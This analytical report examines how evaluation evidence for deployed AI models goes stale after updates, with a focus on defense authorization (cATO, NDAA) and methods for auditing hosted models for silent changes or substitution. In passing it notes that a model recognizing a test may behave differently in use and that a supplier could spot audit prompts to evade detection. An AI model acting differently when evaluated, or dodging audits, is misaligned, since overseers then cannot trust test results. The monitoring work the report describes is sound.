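New errors after an update, called negative flips, are also a known problem in image recognition. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), they are most likely when the update adds categories. The headquarters might therefore expect new errors if it added a third label, such as "immediate", and retrained the model to use it.

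### How often updates create new errors

The 35 new errors in the example are invented, but recent measurements suggest an exchange of this size is ordinary. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave two versions of Meta's Llama model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as better or worse only if the change was statistically significant and the chance of a correct answer had moved by at least 20 percentage points. The first row below is from Cacioli and the others are from Xu and Wu.

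| Update | Type of question | Change in score (points) | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple choice | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad math | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

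The Llama update comes closest to the worked example because its small gain in the total was the net result of a much larger gain and a much larger loss. Among the questions where change was measurable, the new version tended to do worse on physics and better on law, psychology and economics. Someone who upgraded because of the higher total and used the model for physics would probably have been worse off.

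Xu and Wu's evidence is stronger than Cacioli's. When they shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance alone would produce, their method found none. Cacioli's similar check supported the declines for Llama but not for Qwen. However, Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so an assistant that sorts most reports easily would probably show fewer changes. Yu and colleagues found a lower figure when Google's Gemini Flash Lite went from version 3.1 to 3.5. Overall agreement with the human graders rose, but the new version misgraded 5.7% of the passages that the old version had graded correctly.

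Some new errors are not caused by the update, because a model can answer the same question differently at different times. When Xu and Wu took one answer from each version, 175 comparisons went from right to wrong. Only 87 of those were among the 202 declines they had established with 50 answers. Comparing single answers therefore missed more than half of the real declines, and about half of the declines it flagged were doubtful or wrong. Before blaming the supplier for all 35 new errors, the headquarters should run the old version twice and count how many answers change between runs.

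### Regression tests for models

Software engineers rerun old tests after every change to check that nothing has broken, which they call regression testing. They can do this with models too. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. Because a model may reasonably reword an answer, testers look for new factual errors or weaker refusals and don't require identical text.

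Abbassi and Da Silva (2025) built ReCatcher, a tool that compares two versions of a code-writing model for correctness, code quality and speed. They found that fine-tuning on other programming languages could raise the rate of syntax errors in Python by up to 12%.

Software and models both have regression tests, but a pass can prove more about software. If a program handles a report with an extra space in it, an engineer may be able to read the code and see that it removes extra spaces from every report. A model's pass is evidence about similar cases, and it can be hard to tell which cases are similar. In one example from *Alteron* (2026), a testing tool for text classifiers, an update raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. On matched examples, however, the share of answers that survived the insertion of extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%, a decline that a test set of neatly typed reports would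 have missed.

Testers can add messy reports to the tests once they think of that problem, but they can't find the problems they missed by inspecting the weights.

Tests of ordinary software have limits too. Programs with more than a few inputs have too many possible combinations to test, and some programs pass a test on one run and fail it on another, which engineers call flakiness. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote on two consecutive days. The first version passed every test, but the second failed a test for safe encoding. An unannounced change by the supplier could explain the difference, but so could ordinary variation between runs, and such a small, manual comparison can't distinguish them.

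### Failures without an error message

Xu and Wu's instruction-following test shows how a model can fail without losing ability. The score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored superficial differences in format. Sol followed the instructions about as well as GPT-5.5 but was less exact about the form of its answers.

The software at the headquarters might look for the word "URGENT" at the beginning of each answer. If a new model starts with "This report is urgent because", badly written software may file the report as routine, while better software would reject the answer and alert an engineer. But neither would catch the error if the model labeled an urgent report "ROUTINE" in the correct format.

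Ordinary programs also fail silently. One that confuses miles with kilometers may produce a plausible number and no error message. If the headquarters replaced the model with a hand-written filter that marked every report containing "casualty" as urgent, the filter would misfile "two men hurt", also without an error message. Whether a failure is silent depends mainly on the task. A program can check that a date is valid, but only an experienced person can judge whether a report is urgent. The fourth premise is therefore true only as a matter of degree. Organizations tend to give models the jobs for which nobody can write a rule, and mistakes in those jobs are hard to detect automatically.

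### Fixed models and changing programs

An open-weight model on the headquarters' own servers can be as fixed as any program. An engineer can record the hash of the weights and check daily that nobody has altered them. Yu and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that models run this way give identical answers when set to always choose the most probable token. Even if a change of hardware affected a few borderline answers, that would hardly distinguish models from software, since programs also depend on hardware, settings and other programs.

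A hosted program can change as often as a hosted model. CISA says that frequent changes make inventories harder to apply to cloud software, and that producing a new inventory for each change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. When the headquarters reaches a model through an API, it can't compute the model's hash because it never has the file. The G7 group advises recording the value as unknown in such cases. The headquarters would have the same difficulty with a hosted mapping service that contained no AI.

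Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list updates outside the owner's control among the features that make AI different. Safety cases are the structured arguments that engineers use to show that an aircraft or a nuclear plant is acceptably safe. This difference seems weak, because such updates result from how the software is bought, and an organization can avoid them by hosting the model itself. Lee, Zhu and colleagues also concede that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and conditions that change over time.

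Their better argument is that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, whereas engineers traditionally design a system to a specification. A program that departs from its specification has a fault, and somebody can look for the cause. No specification lists which urgent reports the assistant should catch and which it may miss. The headquarters discovered the 10% miss rate in January and decided to tolerate it. When the model changes, the headquarters can't work out the new rate from a design document, so it has to discover the rate again.

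With present tools, stale model evidence differs in kind from stale software evidence in one way. Engineers can often use a program's code to justify keeping an old test result after a change, but they can't use a model's weights that way. This difference is enough to make model updates more expensive. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that defense programs will have to keep test teams and equipment that they might otherwise have cut back once a system was in service. The other differences are mostly of degree, or depend on the task and on who hosts the system.

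### A current scan beside an old test

Suppose the headquarters replaces the assistant's model in September and doesn't repeat the January test. On October 1 it scans the whole system. The scanner finds no known vulnerabilities in the libraries and no malicious code in the weights file, and the hash of the new weights matches the supplier's. The authorization package now contains a clean October scan of the current system and a table of January test results for the old model.

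The scan is current, but it only compared the files in use with the latest catalog of flaws. It didn't test how the model sorts reports, so a model that missed half of the urgent ones would have produced the same clean result. The January table describes a model that the headquarters no longer runs. Scanning more often won't bring that table up to date, even if the software team has a continuous authorization and scans every release.

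The opposite can also happen. If the headquarters had kept the old model and someone had published a serious flaw in the logging library on October 2, the scan would have gone out of date overnight, but the January test results would have been as good as before. In its AI guide, DoD tells authorizing officials that vulnerabilities are "only one component" of a decision about how much risk to tolerate. If the package has a single "last assessed" date, the official can't tell which component it refers to. The scan and the sorting test each need their own date and a record of the exact version scanned or tested.

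## What continuous authorization checks today

A software team with a continuous authorization (cATO) can scan each new release automatically and put it into service the same day, without asking an official to authorize the system again. The Department of Defense wants more of its software to reach users this way. Its rules for these teams specify what they must monitor, so any department requirement to keep retesting a model's behavior would probably be there.

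### Approving the pipeline

An ordinary ATO covers a system as it stood when the team wrote the package. A cATO covers the team's way of making changes, and in particular its pipeline, the series of automated steps that builds new code, checks it and puts it into service. Some of these steps are control gates, which stop a release that fails a check. Under the Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, a team has to explain what opens and closes each gate and demonstrate it in action. (DevSecOps is a way of working in which developers, security staff and operators share one set of automated tools.)

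Before a team can get a cATO, it needs an ordinary ATO with no open problems rated high or very high. Assessors then examine the team's tools, processes and people. If the authorizing official thinks the monitoring is good enough, the request goes to the department's chief information security officer (CISO), who decides. Once the cATO is granted, a cybersecurity service monitors the system. If something goes beyond the agreed limits, the service can start a review, and the CISO may revoke the cATO. The system can then return to its original ATO if the previous authorizing official approves.

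Suppose the headquarters has a pipeline like this, and in July an engineer rewrites the assistant's instructions. The pipeline runs its security checks, which all pass, and releases the new version within the hour. If the new wording makes the assistant miss twice as many urgent reports, the pipeline will not block the release unless somebody has added a gate that runs the sorting test.

When a supplier changes a hosted model, the change may not go through the pipeline's gates, because they check what the team releases and the team hasn't released anything.

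### From 2014 to the Risk Management Construct

Carroll traces the formal requirement for continuous monitoring to 2014, but more than a decade later, few programs achieve it. Much of the work is manual and is done by the same few staff who also handle new authorizations, so officials mostly still wait for an ATO to expire before they look at a system again.

The Air Force tried a different approach in 2018. Rise8's *cATO Playbook* (2023) cites a memorandum from April 18 of that year on "ongoing authorization" for software that changes frequently. That same year, Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained a continuous authorization for its pipeline, so its developers could release validated updates without a new authorization for each one. A February memo from the Department of Defense (2022) set department-wide conditions. A team must monitor its security controls continuously, respond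 to cyberattacks in real time, and use an approved DevSecOps design, which MeriTalk describes as including a secure software supply chain. The 2024 evaluation criteria list the evidence for meeting those conditions.

In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which organizes security work into five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring begins when a system goes into service, and dashboards show threats as they appear. The announcement refers to the "previous" Risk Management Framework, although the instruction that makes the framework binding is still in force. The construct's ten principles, which include automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring and the reuse of assessments, are all about cybersecurity or ways of organizing it. Carroll considers the construct the most comprehensive reform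 so far but too recent to judge, and doubts that it will help much with AI systems that run outside the cloud, such as drone swarms.

A newer instruction comes closer to testing whether software does its job. The department's chief information officer signed it on August 31, 2026, and it took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It connects operational evaluations with release pipelines and has teams plan their testing early (Vance, 2026, *DOW CIO Issues Instruction to Accelerate Mission Software*). A headquarters could reasonably take this as a reason to require a passing sorting test before release, although the instruction covers software in general and the approval it requires for AI services is a cybersecurity authorization.

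### What the criteria measure

A team that applies for a cATO has to supply evidence on these subjects:

| Subject | What the criteria ask for |
|---|---|
| Security controls | A schedule of checks, which can run every second if automated or once a year if manual |
| Vulnerabilities | Continuous tracking on every part of the system, with deadlines for repairs |
| Components | A software bill of materials for each product that passes through the pipeline, and an archive of old ones |
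| Resistance to attack | A penetration test by a qualified outsider within 90 days, then every year |
| Intruders and insiders | Intrusion detection, analysis of logs, and a working group on insider threats |
| The pipeline | Automated configuration, and a description of every gate |
| Staff | Training for each role, and rehearsals of security incidents |

The list is demanding, and a team that satisfies it will know far more about its system's security than one that updates a document each year. But the list doesn't include an error rate, a check for input drift, or a comparison of the model's old and new answers.

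Some of the wording could cover them. One example of a suitable rule gives authorizing officials real-time access to test results and to "performance metrics at the platform or application level". The assistant is an application and its miss rate is a performance metric, so an official could use this rule to ask for the miss rate on the dashboard. But in a document about cybersecurity, most readers will probably take "performance metrics" to mean speed and uptime.

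The people who implement these rules seem to read them that way. ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* comes from a working group of government and industry specialists, who wrote it in a personal capacity. It recommends 12 measures, such as the average time to install a security patch, and an alarm threshold for each. Readers could mistake two of them for measures of a model's performance. The "false positive rate" is the share of security alerts that turn out to be wrong, with an alarm at 10% for the most sensitive systems. "Compliance drift" is how far a system has departed from security standards, with an alarm at 5%. The assistant could have excellent scores on both and still miss half of the urgent reports.

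### Criteria for AI systems

In its 2025 guide to AI and cybersecurity, DoD calls the ability to monitor an AI system's performance and continuing security "of utmost importance" and lists drift and degradation among the threats to models in use. The guide gives specific instructions for monitoring security but leaves the standards for checking performance to CDAO and the systems' owners. An authorizing official can accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, as long as someone records the reasons and obtains an exception to policy.

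The guide acknowledged that the ordinary cATO criteria might not be enough for AI systems, and said that CDAO and the chief information officer would continue to define requirements for those that seek a cATO. A year later, in July 2026, DoW CIO's public library listed three documents on continuous authorization: the 2022 memo, the DevSecOps criteria and an implementation guide for them. None was specific to AI. The public record therefore shows only a plan to define criteria for AI, though some may exist out of public view, because the library keeps some memos behind a login that requires a government card.

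The general criteria don't exclude software that contains a model. A team that shows it scans, patches and monitors the software well could therefore obtain a cATO for the assistant.

### What Congress has ordered

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) became law on December 18, 2025, and requires the department to set up a team from across its organizations, led by the head of CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include standards for models' performance, procedures for testing them, security requirements, and "time periods for validating" them. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so an assistant for meeting notes need not go through the same tests as one that sorts casualty reports.

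The deadlines run over two years:

- June 1, 2026: set up the team.
- January 1, 2027: name the organizations that will lead on particular uses of AI.
- June 1, 2027: finish the framework.
- January 1, 2028: assess every major AI system with it.

Only the first date has passed. The department has to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each step, but the section doesn't require a public announcement. The office in charge, CDAO, faced problems with collaboration and staffing in its work on responsible AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO recommended that CDAO define who does what in its existing forum on responsible AI and how often the forum should meet. CDAO is also responsible for the team in section 1533, which is separate from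 that forum.

The phrase about time periods matters most for stale evidence, but it is ambiguous. It could mean how long a validation remains good, how often testers must repeat the work, or how quickly they must finish. The last reading is possible because Congress gave the team the purpose of enabling "rapid development or procurement". An expiry date would force someone to look at the January results again, while a deadline for testers would only produce the first set sooner. The team will have to choose a meaning, because the deadline for assessing major systems could be met by assessing each one once.

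Many systems will also fall outside that last requirement because it covers only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year, a link to a sensitive information system and a role in the department's operations or business. If only a few dozen duty staff use the assistant, nobody has to assess it by January 2028, even though a missed report could cost lives. GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal, easily passes the 500-user test. In June 2026 the Department of War said that more than 1.6 million people had used it in its first six months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on it. But each agent with its own instructions and tools is a separate configuration, and most agents probably have far fewer than 500 users.

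Two other parts of the same act apply sooner. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required a policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. The policy must cover monitoring against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which would not include a legitimate update that makes a model worse. Section 1521 sets time limits for authorizing officials' work on cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Carroll adds that the section allows appeals when an authorization is late and requires officials to justify delays in writing. Section 1521 has no similar rule for officials who authorize a system based on an old test.

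### New models within 30 days

Three weeks after the act became law, the Secretary of War issued a new AI strategy in a memo to the department's senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). The Secretary told CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". The Secretary wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old".

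A new model does not by itself provide new evidence, however. A model released 30 days ago has almost no record in use, and the headquarters took five months after its January test to get a signature.

The Secretary also listed ATOs and "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It can't waive section 1533, but the framework under that section isn't due until June 2027. Until then, the board can waive a model test required only by the department's own instructions or guidance.

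The strategy does call for measurement. CDAO must report every month on how quickly the leading projects deploy their systems, and must develop measures of how much people use AI and how it affects their missions. It also had 90 days to set benchmarks for models' "objectivity", by which the Secretary meant freedom from ideological tuning. Otherwise the strategy relies on giving users AI and gathering their feedback "within days not years". This should work well for faults users can see. The duty staff would complain about false alarms on the first morning, but they could take much longer to notice that more of the urgent reports were ending up in the routine pile.

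The 30-day target is ambitious by past standards. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts it with the 18 months Microsoft needed to bring GPT-4 to its cloud service for top-secret work. Tucker reported that ChatGPT's security testing also took months, but ChatGPT was new to the portal, and testing a new version of an approved product may take less time.

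### Carroll on delay

Carroll argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. The most serious example comes from a former intelligence officer who said on a podcast about defense software that he or she "firmly believed" software was the reason a number of civilians had died, and that fixes for known operational problems were ready but waiting for an ATO. This is one person's account, and it lacks the details a reader would need to check it. But the mechanism is plausible and directly relevant to stale evidence, because a process designed mainly for security kept users from getting repairs for known faults in how the software worked.

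The program manager in Carroll's hypothetical drone program has the same problem on a smaller scale. Soon after the ATO is granted, the drones need an update. Because the rule on "significant" changes is so vague, the manager can either release the update without getting approval first or wait months while operators use a version with known faults.

Carroll wants officials to stop treating the remaining security controls as a checklist once a system meets the most important ones. Programs would instead pay for AI agents that attack the system continuously and without warning, as a skilled intruder would. Human experts who can do this are scarce, and agents could run far more often. Carroll accepts that the agents will make mistakes and that staff may trust them too much, but argues that assessors already work through checklists for technology they don't understand.

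Similarly, Mitchell reported that the Army plans to add frontier AI models to Project Gatekeeper, its new scheme for accrediting vendors' software, to speed up security testing.

Automated attackers would catch some behavioral failures. They might find the phrase that makes the assistant mark any report as routine, because a hostile outsider would want to use it. But they wouldn't be designed to detect that the units had started dictating their reports or that a new model was weaker on injuries. This isn't a fault in Carroll's proposal, which presents the attacks as a security measure, but a clean result from them wouldn't be fresh evidence of performance.

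Another of Carroll's recommendations could make this problem worse for models. An ATO from any military or intelligence official would let other services field the same system immediately, except for systems on a short list such as nuclear command and control. This would avoid a lot of pointless repetition for a firewall, but for the assistant it would apply the January results to units whose reports were never in the test. Carroll recognizes that a new unit's circumstances can leave the first security assessment "completely outdated" and relies on the automated attackers to deal with that, but they can't do the same for an outdated miss rate.

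### Khlaaf on testing

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks the department already moves too fast. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than CDAO took to award contracts to four suppliers of frontier models. She also pointed out that the department had recently halved the office of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and said the cut "speaks for itself". In her view, the department is encouraging faster adoption without the rigorous processes it has used since the 1980s.

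The cut is the strongest part of this argument. An office with half the people must put fewer systems through operational testing or test them less thoroughly. Congress has protected a small part of this work. Section 1507 of the 2026 act bars the department from eliminating certain cyber assessment capabilities and red teams that support operational testing unless it first sends Congress a certification. That protects tests of whether someone can break into a system, but it doesn't stop the department from cutting other kinds of operational testing.

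Khlaaf's inference from the contracts is weaker. She concluded from public information that the models had clearly not been properly assessed, but contract announcements seldom describe testing, and models can be tested after the contract is awarded.

She also cited Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as proof that a supplier can push a model towards a particular view by editing its system prompt. xAI blamed an accident, but customers had no say in the change either way. Unlike the rest of her argument, this example supports testing again after a change, because an independent assessment in June 2025, however thorough, would have examined Grok before the July update. Retesting is more pressing now that Grok is in the Pentagon's portal.

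Carroll and Khlaaf disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Carroll mostly objects to cybersecurity paperwork, and Khlaaf wants independent tests of whether a model is safe and fit for use. The department could shorten the paperwork and keep the tests, but the January strategy lists both as obstacles.

### Whether speed makes evidence fresher

Faster approval alone does little to reduce the age of test results. Over a three-year authorization, the assistant's results age from five months to 41, with an average age of 23 months. If the package spent one month in the queue instead of five, the average would fall only to 19 months, because most of the aging happens after the authorization is signed.

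Updates matter more when they are more frequent. Suppose the supplier releases a new model every three months. The table below shows the ways the headquarters can handle this over the three years after the official signs in June.

| Arrangement | Models used | Months on a model that nobody has tested on reports | Greatest age of the running model's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ATO, January model kept throughout | 1 | 0 | 41 months |
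| cATO with security gates only | 12 | 33 | No test after the first model |
| cATO with the sorting test as a gate | 12 | 0 | 8 months for the first model, then 3 |

With security gates only, the January table describes the model in use for three months out of 36. It does so for longer under the slow arrangement, but the headquarters would be using an increasingly old model, and the reports may have changed in the meantime. The third arrangement provides the best evidence about the model. It is as fast as the second except for the time needed to run the test, which is short if the headquarters already has labeled reports.

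Continuous authorization can also remove the expiry date, which ATARC says is unnecessary as long as monitoring keeps supplying the necessary security information. This makes sense for security evidence, because newer evidence keeps replacing the old. But the expiry of an ordinary ATO is also the only scheduled time when an official might ask about the January sorting test. If security monitoring replaces that date and nobody monitors the sorting, the test results can stay in the package indefinitely.

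The effect on users depends on how long faults last. Let *n* be the number of changes, *p* the share that introduce a fault, and *m* the number of extra urgent reports that each fault causes the assistant to miss in a month. Let *D* be the months before anyone notices, and *F* the months needed to get a repair approved. Then:

extra missed reports = *n* × *p* × *m* × (*D* + *F*)

Suppose the slow process allows three changes in three years and the fast one allows 11. The slow process takes five months to approve a repair, and the fast one takes a week. Suppose also that one change in ten doubles the miss rate. With 200 urgent reports a month, that means 20 extra misses a month until someone repairs the fault.

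| Time before anyone notices | Slow process | Fast process |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 32 extra misses | 11 |
| Six months | 66 extra misses | 138 |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefits of the other changes. But the comparison between the two processes doesn't depend on how common or serious the faults are, provided these are the same for both. With these approval times and numbers of changes, the fast process does less harm only if people notice a fault within about a month and a half.

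In the intelligence officer's case, people had already noticed the fault, so saving months on approval had no downside. Khlaaf worries about faults that nobody has found yet, and for those a faster process mainly lets in more changes. The cATO criteria greatly shorten the time before someone notices an intruder or a vulnerable library, but they set no limit on how long a model can go on making more mistakes before anyone checks.

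## How to test whether the fielded system still matches its results

To find such mistakes sooner, the headquarters needs to check whether it is still running the model it tested in January and whether the assistant still misses no more than about one urgent report in ten. It needs both checks because an unchanged model can do worse on new kinds of reports, and a replacement model can do as well as the original.

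### Checking the files and the machine

If the headquarters runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can compare the hash of the weights with the hash from January. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same cryptographic hash, so a match is very strong evidence that the file is the same. The headquarters should also hash the assistant's instructions, settings and serving software.

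A matching hash shows that the right file is on the disk, but not that the server loaded it. Hardware attestation can largely verify what was loaded. The headquarters sends the server a random number. A protected part of the server's hardware hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key that only it holds. The headquarters checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with January's. Because the random number is new each time, the server can't pass by repeating an old reply.

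A supplier could offer attestation for a hosted model without revealing the weights, because the hash discloses almost nothing about them. But the supplier would have to set up its hardware to hash the weights and standing instructions as well as the operating system. Even then, attestation would miss some faults. For example, the servers that received misrouted Claude requests in August 2025 could have been running the right weights with the wrong configuration.

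Suppliers could also attach to each answer a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. A faster scheme exists, but it still requires the supplier's cooperation.

### Comparing new answers with old ones

Without attestation or proofs, the headquarters can check only the model's answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. A tester has to compare the distribution of many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early method for this, which the headquarters could use as follows.

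1. Choose 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue them.
2. On the day of the January test, collect about ten answers to each prompt, stopping each answer at 50 tokens. These 250 answers are the reference.
3. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings and collect another 250.
4. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. Average the counts separately for pairs of January answers, pairs of later answers, and mixed pairs.
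5. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
6. Shuffle the answers at random between the two groups many times and repeat the calculation. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, conclude that something has changed.

Suppose two January answers share 20 tokens on average, and so do two later answers. If a January answer and a later one also share 20 on average, the result is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they share only 17, the result is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6, and the shuffles show how often chance would produce a result that large.

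The test is designed to give a false alarm about 5% of the time. In simulations with 250 answers on each side of the comparison, it detected compressed and watermarked versions of open-weight models with a median success rate of 77.4%. (Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text.) It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

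A detected difference doesn't show that a model has got worse. On a set of programming problems, the size of the difference between two services was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that a pass doesn't prove a reseller provides the real model, because the test covers only the samples it used.

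To use this method on a supplier's model, the headquarters has to save its reference answers in January.

### Cheaper tests

Chauvin and colleagues estimate that running that test every hour for a year would cost $146 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their own method. Their method uses the probabilities that some suppliers report for a model's most likely next tokens. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and checks whether the average probabilities have shifted. In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning.

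The team monitored 189 services for varying periods over more than four months, counting each host's version of a model as a separate service. It found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. That is close to the hypothetical once-a-year rate used earlier to show how uncertainty grows as a test ages, although 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI services appeared to change. The team asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so the count is mostly unconfirmed. The method works only where the host reveals probabilities, as 23% of the services on the marketplace OpenRouter did.

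Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect changes without the probabilities. At the lowest randomness setting, a model should always choose its most likely token. But on a few prompts, two tokens are so close in probability that tiny numerical variations determine which one the model chooses. If the weights change even slightly, one token usually becomes clearly more likely and the other stops appearing.

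The tester finds five such prompts, records 50 answers to each, and collects three more answers to each at every later check. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times on a given prompt in a quarter of checks, but on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In laboratory tests, a changed model scored higher on this measure than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. The best competing method that also used only the text of answers did nearly as well, but would cost $67 a year. The team found usable prompts on about three-quarters of the 131 commercial services it tried. In a separate trial, it followed 53 services for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. One host's public log confirmed that the host had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely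 different model.

These tests are so sensitive that they can't distinguish a new model from a change of hardware. A headquarters that repeated the whole January test after every alarm might spend most of its effort on harmless changes. The sensitive tests can also miss changes that matter. For example, a new filter that blocks reports of gas leaks wouldn't affect the reply to "x". Fifteen answers are also too few to reliably find a fault that affects a small share of requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, a 15-answer check had about an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server.

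A dishonest supplier could recognize such odd prompts and send them to the right model. For this reason, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids recognizable patterns of requests.

### Hosts that substitute a model some of the time

A host could charge for one model and secretly send a tenth of the requests to a cheaper one. This is hard to prove because honest hosts also differ. They use different randomness settings and repetition penalties, and may add their own standing instructions.

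Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each answer by how unlikely the advertised model would be to write it, adjust for the batch's overall randomness, and count the answers that still look out of place. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents, excluding the two to eight minutes of graphics processor time it needs. Across 26 services they classified as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When the host substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On short answers, two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues', detected nothing once Mei and colleagues had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation.

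When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and the answers were long, the new test caught it at most 7% of the time. This is worrying because a careless host might leave an out-of-date release running on some of its servers.

The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so the headquarters could use it to check a contractor that hosts an open-weight model, but not one that offers Claude or GPT.

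### Checking the miss rate

Even if the model is unchanged, the headquarters has to find out how many urgent reports the model misses. It can do this in four main ways.

| Method | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the January test | Effects of a new model or new instructions | New kinds of reports, and inflated scores from leaked test reports |
| Test on fresh reports | Leaks, and trouble with new kinds of reports | Small changes, because the sets differ in difficulty |
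| Label a sample of real reports | Any large rise in misses, whatever the cause | Rare failures, and recent ones if the right answers come late |
| Run two versions side by side | Differences between the versions | Mistakes that both versions make |

Repeating the January test takes little work because the reports already have labels. But each time the headquarters tests a hosted model, it sends the reports to the supplier. If they end up in the training data, the score will rise even if the assistant hasn't improved at sorting new reports. A model that recognizes the test may also behave differently than it does in use. Suppose a new model catches 97% of the urgent reports from January but only 88% of those written after its training ended. A leak is one likely explanation, and a change in the reports is another. Using test data that suppliers have never seen reduces the risk of a leak.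 *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will grade models on exclusive data.

Testing on new reports avoids using ones that leaked earlier, but it makes the comparison with the original results noisier. Even if the true miss rate is 10% both times, the rates measured on two different sets of 200 urgent reports can differ by almost six percentage points by chance. The headquarters could also invent reports of events that haven't happened, such as a chemical attack, but these may be easier to sort than real ones.

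A sample of real reports is the most direct evidence, if somebody can establish the right answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), quotes a warning that these answers are often late, expensive or missing. To count the serious reports that the assistant missed, somebody has to read a random sample of those marked routine, preferably without seeing the assistant's labels. Some right answers emerge only later. If staff label a small fuel leak routine and it turns out a week later to have been serious, their label was wrong.

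Readers make mistakes too, and these matter more when urgent reports are rare. If 10 of 500 reports are urgent and the readers wrongly label 1% of the other 490 as urgent, they add about five false "urgent" reports. The assistant will have correctly marked nearly all of those as routine, so they will look like misses. If the assistant actually missed one of the 10 urgent reports, the readers would count about six misses in 15. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss before it counts.

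When a new model arrives, the headquarters can run it beside the old one on live reports while the staff see only the old model's answers. Experts then need to label only the reports on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on 2% of a sample of 500, that is 10 reports. The comparison shows which model makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't give either model's miss rate, because the experts don't check reports that both models get wrong. It also doesn't show how the staff will react to the new model's flags.

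A sensible plan would combine these methods. The headquarters could repeat the January test after every known change, run a new model beside the old one before switching, and label a sample of real reports every week.

### A weekly sample of 500 reports

In the quiet period, when 2% of reports are urgent, a random sample of 500 contains about 10 urgent ones. Suppose the headquarters raises an alarm whenever the assistant has missed three or more of the 10. If *m* is the miss rate, the chance of exactly *k* misses is

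P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × *m*^*k* × (1 − *m*)^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* reports from 10. For two misses at a miss rate of 10%, for example, this is 45 × 0.01 × 0.43, or about 19%.

| Misses among 10 urgent reports | If the miss rate is still 10% | If it has risen to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| One | 38.7% | 12.1% |
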